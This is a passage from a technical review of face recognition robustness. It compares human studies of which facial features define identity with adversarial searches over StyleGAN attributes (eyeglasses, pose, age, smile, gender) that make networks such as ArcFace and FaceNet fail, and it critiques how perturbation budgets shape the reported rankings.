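Replacing the five features in the first row made a face look as different from the original as another man's face would, so Abudarham and Yovel call them *critical features*. The second and third rows show that the choice of feature matters more than the size of the change. Random replacements of critical features moved a face a shorter distance than extreme replacements of the other five, but viewers saw about twice as much difference. A distance that weights every feature equally is therefore a poor measure of identity. Pérez and colleagues gave each attribute its own budget for a similar reason.

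Abudarham and Yovel conclude that changing the non-critical features does not change a face's identity. This conclusion is too strong, because a score of 0.47 is almost halfway to the score for a stranger, and scores in that condition varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.58. A safer conclusion is that these changes leave people unsure.

Their last experiment suggests that some features are critical because they look much the same from different angles, which makes them more useful for recognising someone in a new picture. Sixty people compared individual features on two faces, either both seen from the front or with one turned to a three-quarter view. Turning one face reduced agreement most for jaw width, chin shape, face proportions, and the shape and size of the nose, all among the less reliable features. Most of the critical features, such as eye colour and eyebrow thickness,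 remained about as easy to judge.

According to *Understanding of facial features in face perception*, early studies comparing parts of the face ranked the eyes as most important, followed by the mouth and nose, and later work suggested that eyebrows may matter even more than eyes. In Abudarham and Yovel's experiments, features of the same part differed in importance. Lip thickness and eye shape are critical, but mouth size and the distance between the eyes are not.

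Later experiments suggest that the same critical features matter for familiar faces and for viewers with unusually poor or strong face recognition. In *Same critical features are used for identification* (2019), viewers saw the same picture of each person repeatedly, so they had time to study every feature, but only the reliably judged features affected whom they recognized. *Developmental prosopagnosics and super recognizers rely on the same facial features* (Abudarham, Bate and colleagues, 2021) extended the finding to people with lifelong face blindness and people who are exceptionally good at recognizing faces.

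The experiment's main limit is the kind of face it used. Abudarham and Yovel point out that hair colour varies little among Asian or African faces, so it may not be critical for those faces. They also replaced five features at once, and moving hair from one photograph to another sometimes changed its length and the height of the forehead, so the experiment does not show the effect of any single feature.

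### The same features in trained networks

Abudarham, Grosbard and Yovel (2021) tested networks on edited faces of this kind in *Face recognition depends on specialized mechanisms tuned to view-invariant facial features*. They trained one network to recognise 1,000 people from 300 pictures each, and another of the same design to recognise 1,000 kinds of object. The face network classified 96.5% of the standard LFW pairs correctly, and the object network 69.8%. For each of 25 men, they measured the distance from a reference photograph to four others: another picture of the same man, a version with changed non-critical features, one with changed critical features, and a picture of someone else.

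Changing critical features affected the distances between faces no more than changing non-critical ones when distances were measured in raw pixels, but much more when they were measured in the face network's final layers. The face network's distances also resembled human ratings of the same pairs, with a statistical mismatch of 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.74 for the object network. The face network was trained without labels for lips or eyebrows, so learning to tell people apart was enough to make it respond to features that people also use.

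This response develops late in the network. When Abudarham and colleagues retrained only the last stage of the object network on faces, accuracy reached 83.3%. Retraining the last two stages raised it to 95.7% and produced nearly the same pattern of distances as full training on faces. Across the 17 layers of the face network, sensitivity to critical features correlated with accuracy at 0.98. This correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because any measure that grows steadily from the first layer to the last would also correlate strongly with accuracy.

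In *Concurrent emergence of view invariance, sensitivity to critical features*, Rosemblaum, Guy and colleagues (2025) trained networks on 64 collections of faces, ranging from 2 to 1,000 people and from 1 to 300 pictures of each. Accuracy never exceeded 75% with fewer than ten people or fewer than five pictures per person, so a network needs training pictures that show both how people differ and how one person varies. Across collections, sensitivity to critical features accounted for 89% of the variation in accuracy, compared with 30% for non-critical features. It also accounted for 86% of the variation in how well the networks placed pictures of one person's turned head closer together than frontal pictures of two people. In a network trained on the full dataset, a picture of a man with his critical features changed was about as far from the original as a picture of a different man.

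These results support a limited similarity between people and networks. More training data could separately improve accuracy and increase sensitivity to critical features, so the correlation does not prove that this sensitivity produces the accuracy. Abudarham and colleagues say that the networks need not measure lip thickness or eye shape. They may respond to something that usually changes with those features.

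Networks may also use information that people mostly set aside. Leroy and colleagues cite 2024 work by Ren and colleagues, who reconstructed faces from embeddings and found that jawline and facial proportions were more prominent than expression or head pose. Jaw width and facial proportions are among the features people judge poorly across views. The result does not show that these features matter more to a network than lips or eyebrows, because Ren and colleagues compared them with expression and pose.

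### Likeness to a colleague

Two systems can give similar answers for different reasons. Daube, Xu et al. (2021), in *Grounding deep neural network predictions of human categorization behavior*, tested for this with a generator that controls a face's three-dimensional shape separately from its surface colouring, or *texture*. The 14 participants all knew the same four colleagues. In 1,800 trials per colleague, each participant picked which of six random faces looked most like that colleague and rated the likeness on a six-point scale.

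Daube and colleagues then trained five networks with the same basic design on about three million generated pictures, giving each network a different task. One used a triplet loss like FaceNet's, one learned to name 2,004 people, and a third learned to name the people and six other properties of the picture. The other two were *autoencoders*, which compress a picture into a short vector and then redraw it. One had to redraw every face from the front, whatever its original pose. For each network, Daube and colleagues used a weighted sum of the numbers in its embedding to predict each participant's ratings of faces they had held back. They also predicted the ratings in a similar way directly from the generator's settings for shape and texture.

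Shape, but not texture, predicted the ratings. The autoencoder that generated frontal views predicted them best, while the triplet network and the network trained only to identify people did worse. The better a network's predictions, the more they overlapped with those from shape, which suggests that the successful networks used the same shape information as the participants. Daube and colleagues suggest that a network trained only to tell people apart can succeed with a few isolated features, whereas redrawing a face requires information about the whole face.

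A simple statistical compression of the pixels, with no neural network, did almost as well as the autoencoders on these ratings, but only because none of the faces in that test were turned. In a second test, 12 new participants said which colleague, if any, an altered face most resembled. Some faces were turned 30 degrees to the left or right, some looked 80 years old and some had the opposite sex. The pixel method matched human choices poorly on turned faces, and the frontal-view autoencoder matched them best overall.

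The finding about texture conflicts with other research. Andrews, a vision researcher at York, writes that a range of evidence points to texture being more important than shape for recognising identity. Hair colour and eye colour, two of the five critical features, are also surface properties. A difference in tasks might explain the conflict. Daube and colleagues had participants compare randomly generated faces with their memory of a colleague, whereas Abudarham and Yovel had participants decide whether two photographs in front of them showed the same man.

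Each participant also judged likeness in a consistent but personal way, so the best models predicted an individual's ratings better than other participants' ratings did. Human ground truth for identity is therefore an average over people who may be looking for different things.

### Which of the five attributes belong to identity

The human studies provide more evidence about some of the five attributes that Pérez and colleagues changed than about others. None of the studies used the same StyleGAN directions or perturbation budgets.

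| Attribute | Closest human evidence | Do viewers treat it as part of identity? |
|---|---|---|
| Pose | Liang and colleagues: turns of up to 30 degrees | No, within that range |
| Smile | Liang and colleagues: expressions from a frown to a broad smile | No |
| Eyeglasses | None of these experiments added or removed them | Untested |
| Age | Liang and colleagues: two steps younger or older | Mostly not, for moderate changes |
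| Gender | Daube and colleagues: resemblance to a colleague of the opposite sex | Unclear |

The lack of evidence on eyeglasses matters because the attacks of Pérez and colleagues altered eyeglasses more than any other attribute, relative to the budgets. Putting on glasses doesn't change who someone is, but it may make them harder to recognise. Pérez and colleagues say that people have this difficulty too, but cite no evidence. Their claim is plausible, since frames and lenses can obscure the eyes and eyebrows, where three of the five critical features are. If people fail on the same pictures as a network, the network is still wrong, but the mistake isn't unique to machines.

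The two meanings of identity can conflict when a face ages. A real person remains the same person at any age, so a network that fails to match a man at 20 with himself at 60 is wrong even if every human viewer also fails. But ageing changes hair colour and can change eyebrows and lips, so it can alter several critical features at once. A generated face has no biographical record, so viewers' judgement is the only available test of whether its aged version shows the same person. An age edit can therefore preserve identity in the biographical sense and still fail this test if viewers see two different people. Small age changes largely avoid the conflict, at least in adults.

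It is even harder to say whether a gender edit preserves identity. Liang and colleagues treated the male and female versions of a starting face as different people and never asked viewers to compare them. Daube and colleagues did show opposite-sex versions of known colleagues, but they asked about resemblance and describe the altered faces as siblings. A man's sister may look more like him than anyone else does and still be a different person. But a real person can also change how masculine or feminine they look and remain the same person. The StyleGAN direction is based on a label for appearance, so it can combine changes a person could easily make, such as longer hair, with changes to the shape of the face. It is sensible that gender has the smallest budget of the five, but no human data show that 0.2 is the right limit, so a failure after a gender edit is weak evidence that a network has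 made a mistake.

Experimenters could use Abudarham and Yovel's scale to set the budgets by measurement. They could move generated faces further and further along one direction, ask viewers whether each still shows the original person, and set the budget where $D$ reaches an agreed value, such as 0.25. They could then test combinations of attributes to see whether the region in which people accept the face is really an ellipsoid. $D$ requires a second, unedited picture of the same person, which doesn't exist for a generated face. A version with the head turned slightly could take its place, since viewers generally accept small changes of pose.

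## Which small changes make a network fail to recognise a face

A network is *sensitive* to an attribute if a small change to that attribute can alter the network's answer without changing who the person is. Random changes measure this badly, because most do no harm and a tester could easily miss the few that do. Pérez and colleagues therefore searched, within their budgets, for the most damaging change to each face. A network's *robust accuracy* is the share of faces it still recognises after the changes found by such a search.

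### Searching inside the ellipsoid

The search method is *projected gradient descent*, a standard way of finding adversarial examples. It starts from a random change $\delta$ inside the ellipsoid of allowed changes. StyleGAN turns the altered latent code into a picture, the network compares that picture with the gallery, and a loss $\mathcal L$ measures how poorly the network picks out the right person, $y$. The computer then calculates the gradient of the loss, which is the combination of the five attributes that makes the loss rise fastest, and takes a step that way:

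$$\delta^{k+1}=\Pi\Big(\delta^k+\alpha\,\nabla_\delta\,\mathcal L\big(F(w+V^\top\delta^k),\,y\big)\Big)$$

$F$ stands for the generator followed by the network, $\alpha$ is the step size and $k$ counts the steps. (The word "descent" comes from training, where the same method lowers a loss. Here it raises one.) If a step ends outside the ellipsoid, the projection $\Pi$ replaces the result with the nearest allowed point. Because $M$ is diagonal, this shrinks each attribute by its own factor:

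$$\delta_i^\star=\frac{\delta_i}{1+\lambda/\epsilon_i^2},\qquad \lambda \text{ chosen so that } \sum_{i=1}^{5}\left(\frac{\delta_i^\star}{\epsilon_i}\right)^2=1$$

The sum falls steadily as $\lambda$ grows, so the computer can find the right value by repeatedly halving an interval that contains it.

Suppose a step ends with pose at 0.5 and gender at 0.2, each at the limit of its own budget. Their combined size is 1.41, which exceeds the limit of 1. Projecting back onto the ellipsoid gives $\lambda\approx0.039$ and reduces pose to 0.43 and gender to 0.10. Pose loses 14% of its change and gender loses half, because the projection moves to the nearest point in latent space, where the ellipsoid is narrow in the direction of gender. Repeated projections therefore shrink changes to an attribute with a small budget faster than changes to the others.

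### How many faces survive

Pérez and colleagues put one picture of each of their 100,000 generated people in the gallery and attacked 5,000 of them. They attacked each face from ten random starting points, running ten steps from each. They tested ArcFace and two versions of FaceNet trained on different sets of photographs.

| Network | Robust accuracy | Damaging changes found |
|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 84.9% | 753 |
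| FaceNet, trained on CASIA-WebFace | 76.9% | 1,154 |
| FaceNet, trained on VGGFace2 | 71.0% | 1,449 |

This test is easy in one respect, because each person has only one picture and the altered face is compared with the picture it came from, whereas two ordinary photographs of the same person already lie about 45 degrees apart in ArcFace's embedding. But it may be too hard in another, because a hundred thousand random faces from one generator probably include some close look-alikes, and a slight change could be enough to make the network match a face to the wrong person.

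Robust accuracy also depends on how many people are in the gallery. When Pérez and colleagues enlarged the gallery from 5,000 people to a million and attacked the same faces, robust accuracy fell from around 85% to around 70%. An altered picture of Alice that still matches her in a small office's gallery may match a stranger in a national database. Varying the number of faces attacked from 1,000 to 20,000 made almost no difference, which suggests that attacking 5,000 faces gives a large enough sample.

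The size of the allowed region, set by the choice of budgets, affects the results even more. With every budget cut to a quarter, ArcFace still recognised 98.3% of faces, and the two FaceNets 95.4% and 93.3%. With every budget multiplied by eight, the figures fell to 4.1%, 12.6% and 7.3%, so ArcFace went from the most robust network to the least. Its low score in the larger region is hardly a defect, because changes eight times the budget can easily turn a face into a different person's, and a network is then right to stop matching the two.

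Search effort has a large influence too. Pérez and colleagues repeated the attack on ArcFace with different numbers of starting points and steps.

| Steps from each start | 1 start | 5 starts | 10 starts | 20 starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.2% | 96.8% | 95.0% | 93.2% |
| 5 | 95.0% | 87.8% | 85.8% | 84.3% |
| 10 | 94.1% | 86.1% | 84.5% | 83.4% |
| 20 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 83.8% | 83.0% |

A tester who took one step from one starting point would have reported that ArcFace was almost immune. Adding starting points reveals more failures than adding steps, which suggests that damaging changes lie in separate parts of the region and that a search that starts in the wrong place moves toward a harmless change. Pérez and colleagues suspect that further tuning would uncover more failures.

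These percentages are therefore upper bounds. A successful search produces a picture that anyone can check, but a damaging change may still exist when the search finds none. For example, another method, designed to find the smallest damaging change, found only 3 inside ArcFace's region, where projected gradient descent had found 753. Only a proof can rule out damaging changes, and Pérez and colleagues attempted this only for smoothed versions of the networks.

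However, the bound applies to the region, not the person, because some of the 753 altered faces may show somebody else. A weak search makes a network look better than it is, and generous perturbation budgets make it look worse, so the two errors could partly cancel by an unknown amount.

### Which attributes do the damage

To find out what the damaging changes had in common, Pérez and colleagues measured how each one divided its allowance among the five attributes. They call this allowance energy, and the normalised energy of attribute $i$ is

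$$\hat\delta_i=\frac{\delta_i^2}{\epsilon_i^2\,\lVert\delta\rVert_{M,2}}$$

The five values add up to 1 for a change on the edge of the region. For instance, if a change is 0.4 in eyeglasses and 0.3 in pose, eyeglasses account for 64% of its energy and pose for 36%.

Each damaging change then counts as a weighted vote for every attribute, with the change's normalised energies as the weights. The attribute with the most votes is ranked first, and the procedure repeats with the rest. Before each round, a Friedman test checks whether the remaining attributes differ by more than chance would explain. Afterwards, a Wilcoxon signed-rank test compares each attribute with the one ranked just below it, using paired measurements from the same faces.

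| Network | Order, from most energy to least | Neighbours the test could not separate |
|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | Eyeglasses, pose, age, smile, gender | None |
| FaceNet, CASIA-WebFace | Eyeglasses, age, pose, gender, smile | Pose and gender (p = 0.18), gender and smile (p = 0.30) |
| FaceNet, VGGFace2 | Eyeglasses, age, pose, gender, smile | Pose and gender (p = 0.12), gender and smile (p = 0.12) |

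Eyeglasses rank first for all three networks, and chance is a very poor explanation (p < 10⁻⁹). Smile and gender rank last for all three, but only ArcFace's results clearly separate them from the other attributes. For the FaceNets, the order of the last three attributes could be due to chance.

Energy measures how much the search changed each attribute, which is only indirect evidence of what caused the network's error. If glasses account for 64% of a change's energy and pose for 36%, the pose might still have caused the error. Pérez and colleagues therefore also ran the attack on one attribute at a time, allowing each its full budget. The table shows the robust accuracy that remained.

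| Only attribute changed | ArcFace | FaceNet, CASIA-WebFace | FaceNet, VGGFace2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 95.6% | 88.7% | 86.2% |
| Age | 98.9% | 95.9% | 93.8% |
| Pose | 99.4% | 99.1% | 98.4% |
| Smile | 99.9% | 99.2% | 98.6% |
| Gender | 100% | 99.3% | 98.7% |

Eyeglasses again impair recognition most, followed by age. The FaceNets differ by only 0.1 percentage points on smile and gender, or about five faces in 5,000.

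The table also shows that changing attributes together causes many failures that changing them one at a time does not. ArcFace's failure rates in the single-attribute searches add up to 6.2%, so those searches made it fail on at most 6.2% of faces. The combined search made it fail on 15.1%, so at least 59% of these failures were on faces that no single-attribute search had broken. For example, adding glasses may bring Alice's picture close to the border with Becky, and a slight turn of the head then takes it across.

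Pérez and colleagues conclude that the networks are disproportionately sensitive to eyeglasses. They compare this to a "shortcut", a cue that works well enough in training but fails elsewhere. They suggest storing pictures of each person with and without glasses, or asking people to take their glasses off. They find it satisfying that smile and gender rank low.

### What the budgets do to the ranking

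The ranking needs a baseline, because the attributes had different budgets. Pérez and colleagues do not provide one, but the following calculation, which is not theirs, does. Suppose that near the original face the loss rises in a straight line, at a rate $g_i$ for each unit of movement along attribute $i$. The search then has to solve

$$\max_\delta\ \sum_{i=1}^{5} g_i\delta_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{i=1}^{5}\left(\frac{\delta_i}{\epsilon_i}\right)^2\le1$$

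With $u_i=\delta_i/\epsilon_i$, the ellipsoid becomes a ball and the goal becomes $\sum g_i\epsilon_iu_i$. The best $u$ points in the direction of the numbers $g_i\epsilon_i$, so the share of energy that goes to attribute $i$ is

$$\frac{g_i^2\epsilon_i^2}{\sum_j g_j^2\epsilon_j^2}$$

If the network is equally sensitive to all five directions, every $g_i$ is the same and the shares depend only on the squared budgets.

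| Attribute | Budget $\epsilon$ | $\epsilon^2$ | Expected share of energy | Place for ArcFace | Place for both FaceNets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | 0.8 | 0.64 | 44.8% | 4th | 5th |
| Pose | 0.5 | 0.25 | 17.5% | 2nd | 3rd |
| Age | 0.5 | 0.25 | 17.5% | 3rd | 2nd |
| Eyeglasses | 0.5 | 0.25 | 17.5% | 1st | 1st |
| Gender | 0.2 | 0.04 | 2.8% | 5th | 4th |

If a network were equally sensitive to every attribute, smile would rank first by a wide margin and gender last. The budgets alone would therefore produce gender's last place for ArcFace. Under the same assumptions, ArcFace could be more than twice as sensitive to gender as to eyeglasses per unit of latent distance, and gender would still rank last.

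Smile, by contrast, has the largest budget but ranks only fourth or fifth, so the networks must respond to it weakly. For eyeglasses to take more energy than smile, a unit of movement toward glasses must raise the loss more than 1.6 times as much as a unit of movement toward a smile. Eyeglasses, pose and age all have a budget of 0.5, so differences in budget can't explain why eyeglasses rank first among these three.

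If the budget of 0.2 is the most that gender can change before the face becomes a different person's, then gender's low place in the ranking is correct, because no identity-preserving change of gender does much harm to recognition. If 0.2 is too strict, the ranking understates the network's sensitivity to gender. No human data settle which is true.

The straight-line assumption is rough. Glasses tend to appear abruptly as a latent code moves, so their effect is unlikely to be linear. Ten steps may also be too few to reach the best change, and an unfinished search still partly reflects its random starting point, which on average spreads energy equally over the five attributes. The calculation can show which places in the ranking need an explanation, but not exact sensitivities.

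### Glasses and newer networks

The scores above come from older networks, FaceNet (2015) and ArcFace (2018), tested on generated faces. *CounterFace* (Ramesh, Hooda and colleagues, 2024) tested six systems, including two commercial ones, Amazon's Rekognition and Face++. The researchers made 11,821 pairs of generated faces that differ in one of 20 attributes, usually 75 pairs for each attribute in each of eight demographic groups. To avoid circularity, they did not use a face recognition network to check identity. They surveyed people instead, and for 95% of the 1,583 pairs covered, most respondents agreed that both faces showed the same person.

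The task was verification, with the threshold set so that one in a thousand pairs of strangers would match by mistake. Ordinary glasses and smiles caused few or no misses in the commercial systems and in the newer open networks, AdaFace and MagFace. Sunglasses caused many more misses. The table shows the share of pairs each system failed to match after sunglasses were added or removed.

| System | Group with the fewest misses | Group with the most misses |
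|---|---|---|
| Amazon Rekognition | Black men, 0% | East Asian women, 29.3% |
| AdaFace | Black men, 1.4% | East Asian women, 48.0% |
| MagFace | Black men, 2.7% | East Asian women, 52.0% |
| FaceNet | Indian men, 18.7% | East Asian men, 76.0% |

A network's sensitivity to an attribute thus varies with the group of faces. The same sunglasses can be harmless on one group and severely impair recognition on another. Sensitivity also depends on the version of the network. ArcFace was the most robust network in the experiments of Pérez and colleagues but the most sensitive of the six tested by Ramesh and colleagues, who used a small version with 34 layers. When Ramesh and colleagues relaxed the threshold to allow one false match in a hundred, most failures disappeared for attributes that don't cover the face, but sunglasses and face masks still caused failures.

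When they also included pairs in which other attributes had changed along with the intended one, miss rates rose for most attributes, and rose sharply for facial hair and for things that cover the face. StyleGAN's directions are also entangled, which may have raised the failure counts of Pérez and colleagues in the same way.

Real photographs also suggest that ordinary glasses don't stop a network from recognising a face. In *Unwarping the Lens*, Spetlik, Futschik and colleagues (2026) measured how far removing glasses moves an embedding, to guide a program that removes them from video. They collected 72 pairs of photographs of people wearing their glasses and then without them. The average ArcFace similarity was 0.87, an angle of about 30 degrees. That shift is noticeable, but it is smaller than the roughly 45 degrees that typically separate two photographs of one person, and it would pass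 any ordinary threshold. They don't report the similarity of two photographs taken moments apart with no change of glasses, so it is uncertain how much of the shift the glasses caused.

In a test with artificially darkened glasses, clearing the lenses alone lowered the similarity to 0.968, erasing the frames alone lowered it to 0.982, and doing both lowered it to 0.946. The frames therefore affect the embedding even when the picture of the eyes stays the same.

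A change to a photograph can leave the match correct but reduce the right person's lead over everyone else. In *Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy*, Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024) used a commercial app to add sunglasses to 15,088 good-quality photographs. They searched galleries of 575 people with 100-layer ArcFace and AdaFace networks. For each search they measured the lead, which is the similarity of the best-matching picture of the right person minus that of the best-matching picture of anyone else. Sunglasses reduced the lead by about 0.19, as much as a strong blur or a reduction to 37 by 37 pixels, although photographs with sunglasses still look sharp to people.

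Sunglasses alone rarely caused a misidentification. AdaFace misidentified three of the 575 women and none of the men, and ArcFace made no mistakes. With blur added, the lead shrank by about 0.37, and AdaFace misidentified 4.5% of the women and 1.6% of the men. As in the combined search, changes that were harmless individually caused failures together, this time on real faces. A gallery of 575 is small, and the same reduction in the lead would cause more errors in a larger one.

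The sunglasses added by the app may understate the effect of real ones. In an older collection of photographs of 126 people that includes real sunglasses, these lowered similarity more than the added ones did, possibly because of reflections on the lenses.

Tian and colleagues also added sunglasses to the stored pictures, which is close to the remedy that Pérez and colleagues proposed. Adding them to one picture per person recovered 10% to 16% of the lost lead, and adding them to every picture recovered 28% to 38%. The rest was presumably lost because the lenses hide information. Fewer than 4% of the pictures in WebFace4M, a widely used training set, show dark sunglasses. When they raised the share from zero to 23% in a smaller version of the set, misidentifications of women in sunglasses fell by 43%. Using generated pictures of people in sunglasses reduced them by 57%. At least part of the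 sensitivity therefore comes from the shortage of sunglasses in the training pictures.

### Searches that start from real photographs

*StyleAT* describes BoundStyle, a method that, unlike these tests of glasses, searches for the worst case. It starts from a real photograph, finds a latent code that reproduces it in StyleGAN3, a later version of the generator, and then fine-tunes the generator to make the copy closer. It follows the gradient much as Pérez and colleagues did, but it can move in any direction, up to a distance $\beta$, rather than only along five attributes. It also compares the altered face with a different photograph of the same person, since comparing it with the original would make the match unrealistically easy.

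The researchers attacked seven networks, including a transformer, on 216 pairs of photographs from LFW and 156 from VGG-Face. The match threshold allowed one false match in a hundred. They also asked 181 people whether pairs from the two collections showed the same person. The network columns below show averages over all seven.

| Allowed distance $\beta$ | Networks, LFW | Networks, VGG-Face | People, both collections |
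|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 99% | 99% | about 85% |
| 1 | 93% | 81% | 65% |
| 1.5 | 86% | 73% | 57% |
| 2 | 74% | 60% | 48% |
| 3 | 46% | 37% | 33% |

Newer designs have not removed the weakness. At $\beta=3$ on LFW, the transformer recognised 53% of faces and ArcFace 45%. But people matched the altered faces less often than the networks did at every distance (last column), so many of the networks' failures are on faces that people would also reject. The comparison isn't exact, because the participants had no set false-match rate and missed about 15% of pairs even when the faces were unaltered. Still, at the larger distances it is unclear whether the search found mistakes by the networks or turned the faces into those of different people. Even at $\beta=1$, people's accuracy dropped by 20 points. In the older experiments, budgets were set by eye, which could hide a similar problem.

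BoundStyle's results look different from the earlier ranking. The researchers extracted the main directions of variation from the changes that made one network fail, and inspected the pictures that followed each direction most closely. The first direction made faces older, with thinner hair and more beard. The next four changed lighting and nose shape, made faces younger, turned the head, and altered the width of the face. Eyeglasses do not appear among the five. This doesn't refute the result of Pérez and colleagues, who tested different networks and searched only five attributes. But it suggests that eyeglasses ranked first only among those attributes, which did not include lighting.

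A search through a generator can also succeed by adding faint pixel noise to a picture that seems to show only an older face. To check for this, the researchers applied filters that remove such noise, including JPEG compression. The filters raised accuracy against BoundStyle by at most 6 points, so its visible changes cause most of the recognition failures. They raised accuracy against DiffPrivate, a rival method based on a diffusion model, by up to 31.5 points, so much of the apparent sensitivity to appearance in DiffPrivate's results is sensitivity to noise.

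Training on BoundStyle's altered faces made networks less sensitive, though unevenly. For one convolutional network at $\beta=2$, accuracy rose from 71% to 84% on LFW, but only from 60% to 65% on VGG-Face.

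## Why sensitivity to an attribute differs from reliance on it

Glasses can make a network fail even if it never uses them to tell people apart, because frames and lenses hide parts of the face that it does use. Such a failure shows that the network is sensitive to glasses, but not that it relies on them. A network relies on an attribute to the extent that its answer depends on the information the attribute carries.

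A network can also rely on something that rarely makes it fail. In *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration*, Strehle, Bendiksen and O'Toole (2024) edited faces by changing the spacing of the eyes or of the nose and mouth, or by replacing the eyes or mouth with another person's. In both networks they tested, changing the spacing altered the embedding more than replacing features did. Such a network may depend heavily on face shape, but an adult's eyes stay the same distance apart from one photograph to the next. A search limited to changes that preserve identity would therefore almost never cause a failure by changing face shape.

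### Two quantities in a simple model

Statisticians have a definition of reliance that doesn't involve searching for failures. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) defines *model reliance* by swapping one variable's values between randomly chosen cases, so that the variable no longer carries information, and comparing the average loss before and after:

$$MR=\frac{e_{\text{switch}}}{e_{\text{orig}}}$$

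If the loss doubles, the reliance is 2. If nothing changes, it is 1.

Suppose a model's output is a weighted sum of attributes, with weight $\beta_i$ on attribute $i$, and the true value is that sum plus unrelated noise. Swapping attribute $i$ between two random people then raises the average squared error by $2\beta_i^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X_i)$, where $\mathrm{Var}(X_i)$ is the attribute's variance across people. Changing the attribute within one person by at most $\epsilon_i$ shifts the output by at most $\beta_i\epsilon_i$. The numbers below are invented and assume that one person in five wears glasses.

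| Attribute | Weight | Variance across people | Largest change within one person | Rise in error after swapping | Largest shift within one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face shape | 3 | 1 | 0.05 | 18 | 0.15 |
| Eyeglasses | 1 | 0.16 | 1 | 0.32 | 1 |

This model relies on face shape 56 times as much as on glasses, but glasses can shift its output almost seven times as far as face shape can. The weights alone do not determine either ratio. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) adds that weights do not reflect correlations between variables, whereas model reliance does.

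### A search with no limit on size

Pérez and colleagues tried to get at reliance with a second search, the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB). Unlike their first search, projected gradient descent, FAB can leave the identity-preserving region. It has to change the network's answer, and it tries to do so with the smallest possible change:

$$\min_\delta \lVert\delta\rVert_{M,2}\quad\text{subject to the best match being someone other than } y$$

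Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, designed FAB for changes to pixels. At each step it treats the border between two answers as flat and estimates the distance to it:

$$d=\frac{|f_l-f_c|}{\lVert\nabla f_l-\nabla f_c\rVert}$$

Here $f_c$ is the score of the correct answer, $f_l$ is the score of a rival, and the denominator is the fastest rate at which the gap between them can close. If Alice leads Becky by 0.3 and the gap closes by 0.1 per unit of movement, the border is about 3 units away. FAB moves to the estimated border, choosing a point that also stays fairly close to the original. Once the answer has changed, it moves a tenth of the way back toward the original and tries again, so later crossings tend to be closer to the original. Finally, it searches briefly along the line from the best result to the original for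 a closer point that still changes the answer.

Pérez and colleagues adapted the FAB attack to measure perturbation size in attribute budgets, using the norm $\lVert\delta\rVert_{M,2}$. Targeting all 99,999 other people in the gallery would have taken too much computation, so they targeted ten for each face, with ten starting points and ten steps.

The FAB attack changed the answer for all 5,000 faces on all three networks. The average perturbation size was 3.17 for ArcFace, 2.68 for the FaceNet trained on CASIA-WebFace and 2.44 for the FaceNet trained on VGGFace2. The identity-preserving region ends at a size of 1, so many of the altered faces may show a different person.

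Pérez and colleagues accept this and base their interpretation on it. They describe each altered face as a person who shares some attributes with the original but whom the network classifies as someone different. They argue that the energy that goes into an attribute is therefore related to the network's reliance on it. The table gives the order of the attributes and the neighbouring pairs that did not differ significantly at the 0.01 level.

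| Network | Order under FAB, from most energy to least | Neighbours not separated |
|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | Gender, pose, eyeglasses, age, smile | None |
| FaceNet, CASIA-WebFace | Gender, eyeglasses, pose, age, smile | Gender and eyeglasses, eyeglasses and pose |
| FaceNet, VGGFace2 | Eyeglasses, pose, gender, age, smile | All except age and smile |

Gender, which ranked last for ArcFace under projected gradient descent, now ranks first. Pérez and colleagues find this reasonable, since people probably also use cues they associate with gender. They are satisfied that smile ranks last. They can't explain why a network would rely on pose, and attribute pose's high rank to the flaws StyleGAN produces at extreme angles.

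### From energy to reliance

Pérez and colleagues can infer reliance from energy only if several assumptions hold. FAB's changes must be close to the smallest possible, and the network, rather than the budgets, must determine how the energy is divided among the attributes. Each direction must still change mainly its own attribute at these distances. The attributes that receive the most energy must also be the ones the network uses to tell people apart.

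FAB's changes are far from the smallest possible. Projected gradient descent found damaging changes inside the region for 753 faces on ArcFace, 1,154 on the CASIA-WebFace FaceNet and 1,449 on the VGGFace2 FaceNet, while FAB found them for only 3, 10 and 13 faces. So for at least 750 of the 753 ArcFace faces, FAB returned a larger change than one that projected gradient descent had found.

Croce and Hein report that attacks sometimes drastically overestimate the size of the smallest change, and that computing it exactly is impractical for large networks. The size FAB finds also depends heavily on how much it searches. The table shows the average size for ArcFace with five steps from each start.

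| Search effort | 1 person targeted per face | 5 people | 10 people | 20 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 start | 22.1 | 7.7 | 5.7 | 4.6 |
| 5 starts | 7.6 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| 10 starts | 5.6 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| 20 starts | 4.5 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.6 |

The average was still falling at the largest settings. Taking more steps from each start barely helped, and Pérez and colleagues infer that their modified FAB probably takes poor steps. They suggest redesigning it for face recognition. The choice of targets may be part of the problem, because projected gradient descent succeeds if anyone in the gallery becomes the best match, while FAB targets a few chosen people.

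The budgets could also produce much of the ranking. Suppose a search moved every face by the same latent distance along all five directions, whatever the network did. Each attribute's energy would then be proportional to $1/\epsilon_i^2$:

| Attribute | Budget | Share of energy after equal movement | Place under FAB, ArcFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.2 | 64.8% | 1st |
| Pose | 0.5 | 10.4% | 2nd |
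| Eyeglasses | 0.5 | 10.4% | 3rd |
| Age | 0.5 | 10.4% | 4th |
| Smile | 0.8 | 4.1% | 5th |

A ranking made without any information about either network puts gender first and smile last, the same as for ArcFace and the CASIA-WebFace FaceNet. The tiny p-values for ArcFace don't rule out an explanation that doesn't depend on the network, because the test shows only that the energies differ, not why. That explanation fits the VGGFace2 FaceNet less well, since eyeglasses and pose rank above gender there.

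There is no evidence that FAB moved faces equally in every direction, and a good search for the smallest change would not do so. If the loss rises linearly, the most damaging change of a given size points in the same direction as the smallest change that does a given amount of damage. FAB and projected gradient descent should then divide their energy in the same way, with smile first and gender last on a network equally sensitive to all five directions. FAB travels about three times as far, so a curved decision boundary could explain some of the disagreement. But a poor search could explain it too, and the counts show that FAB searched poorly.

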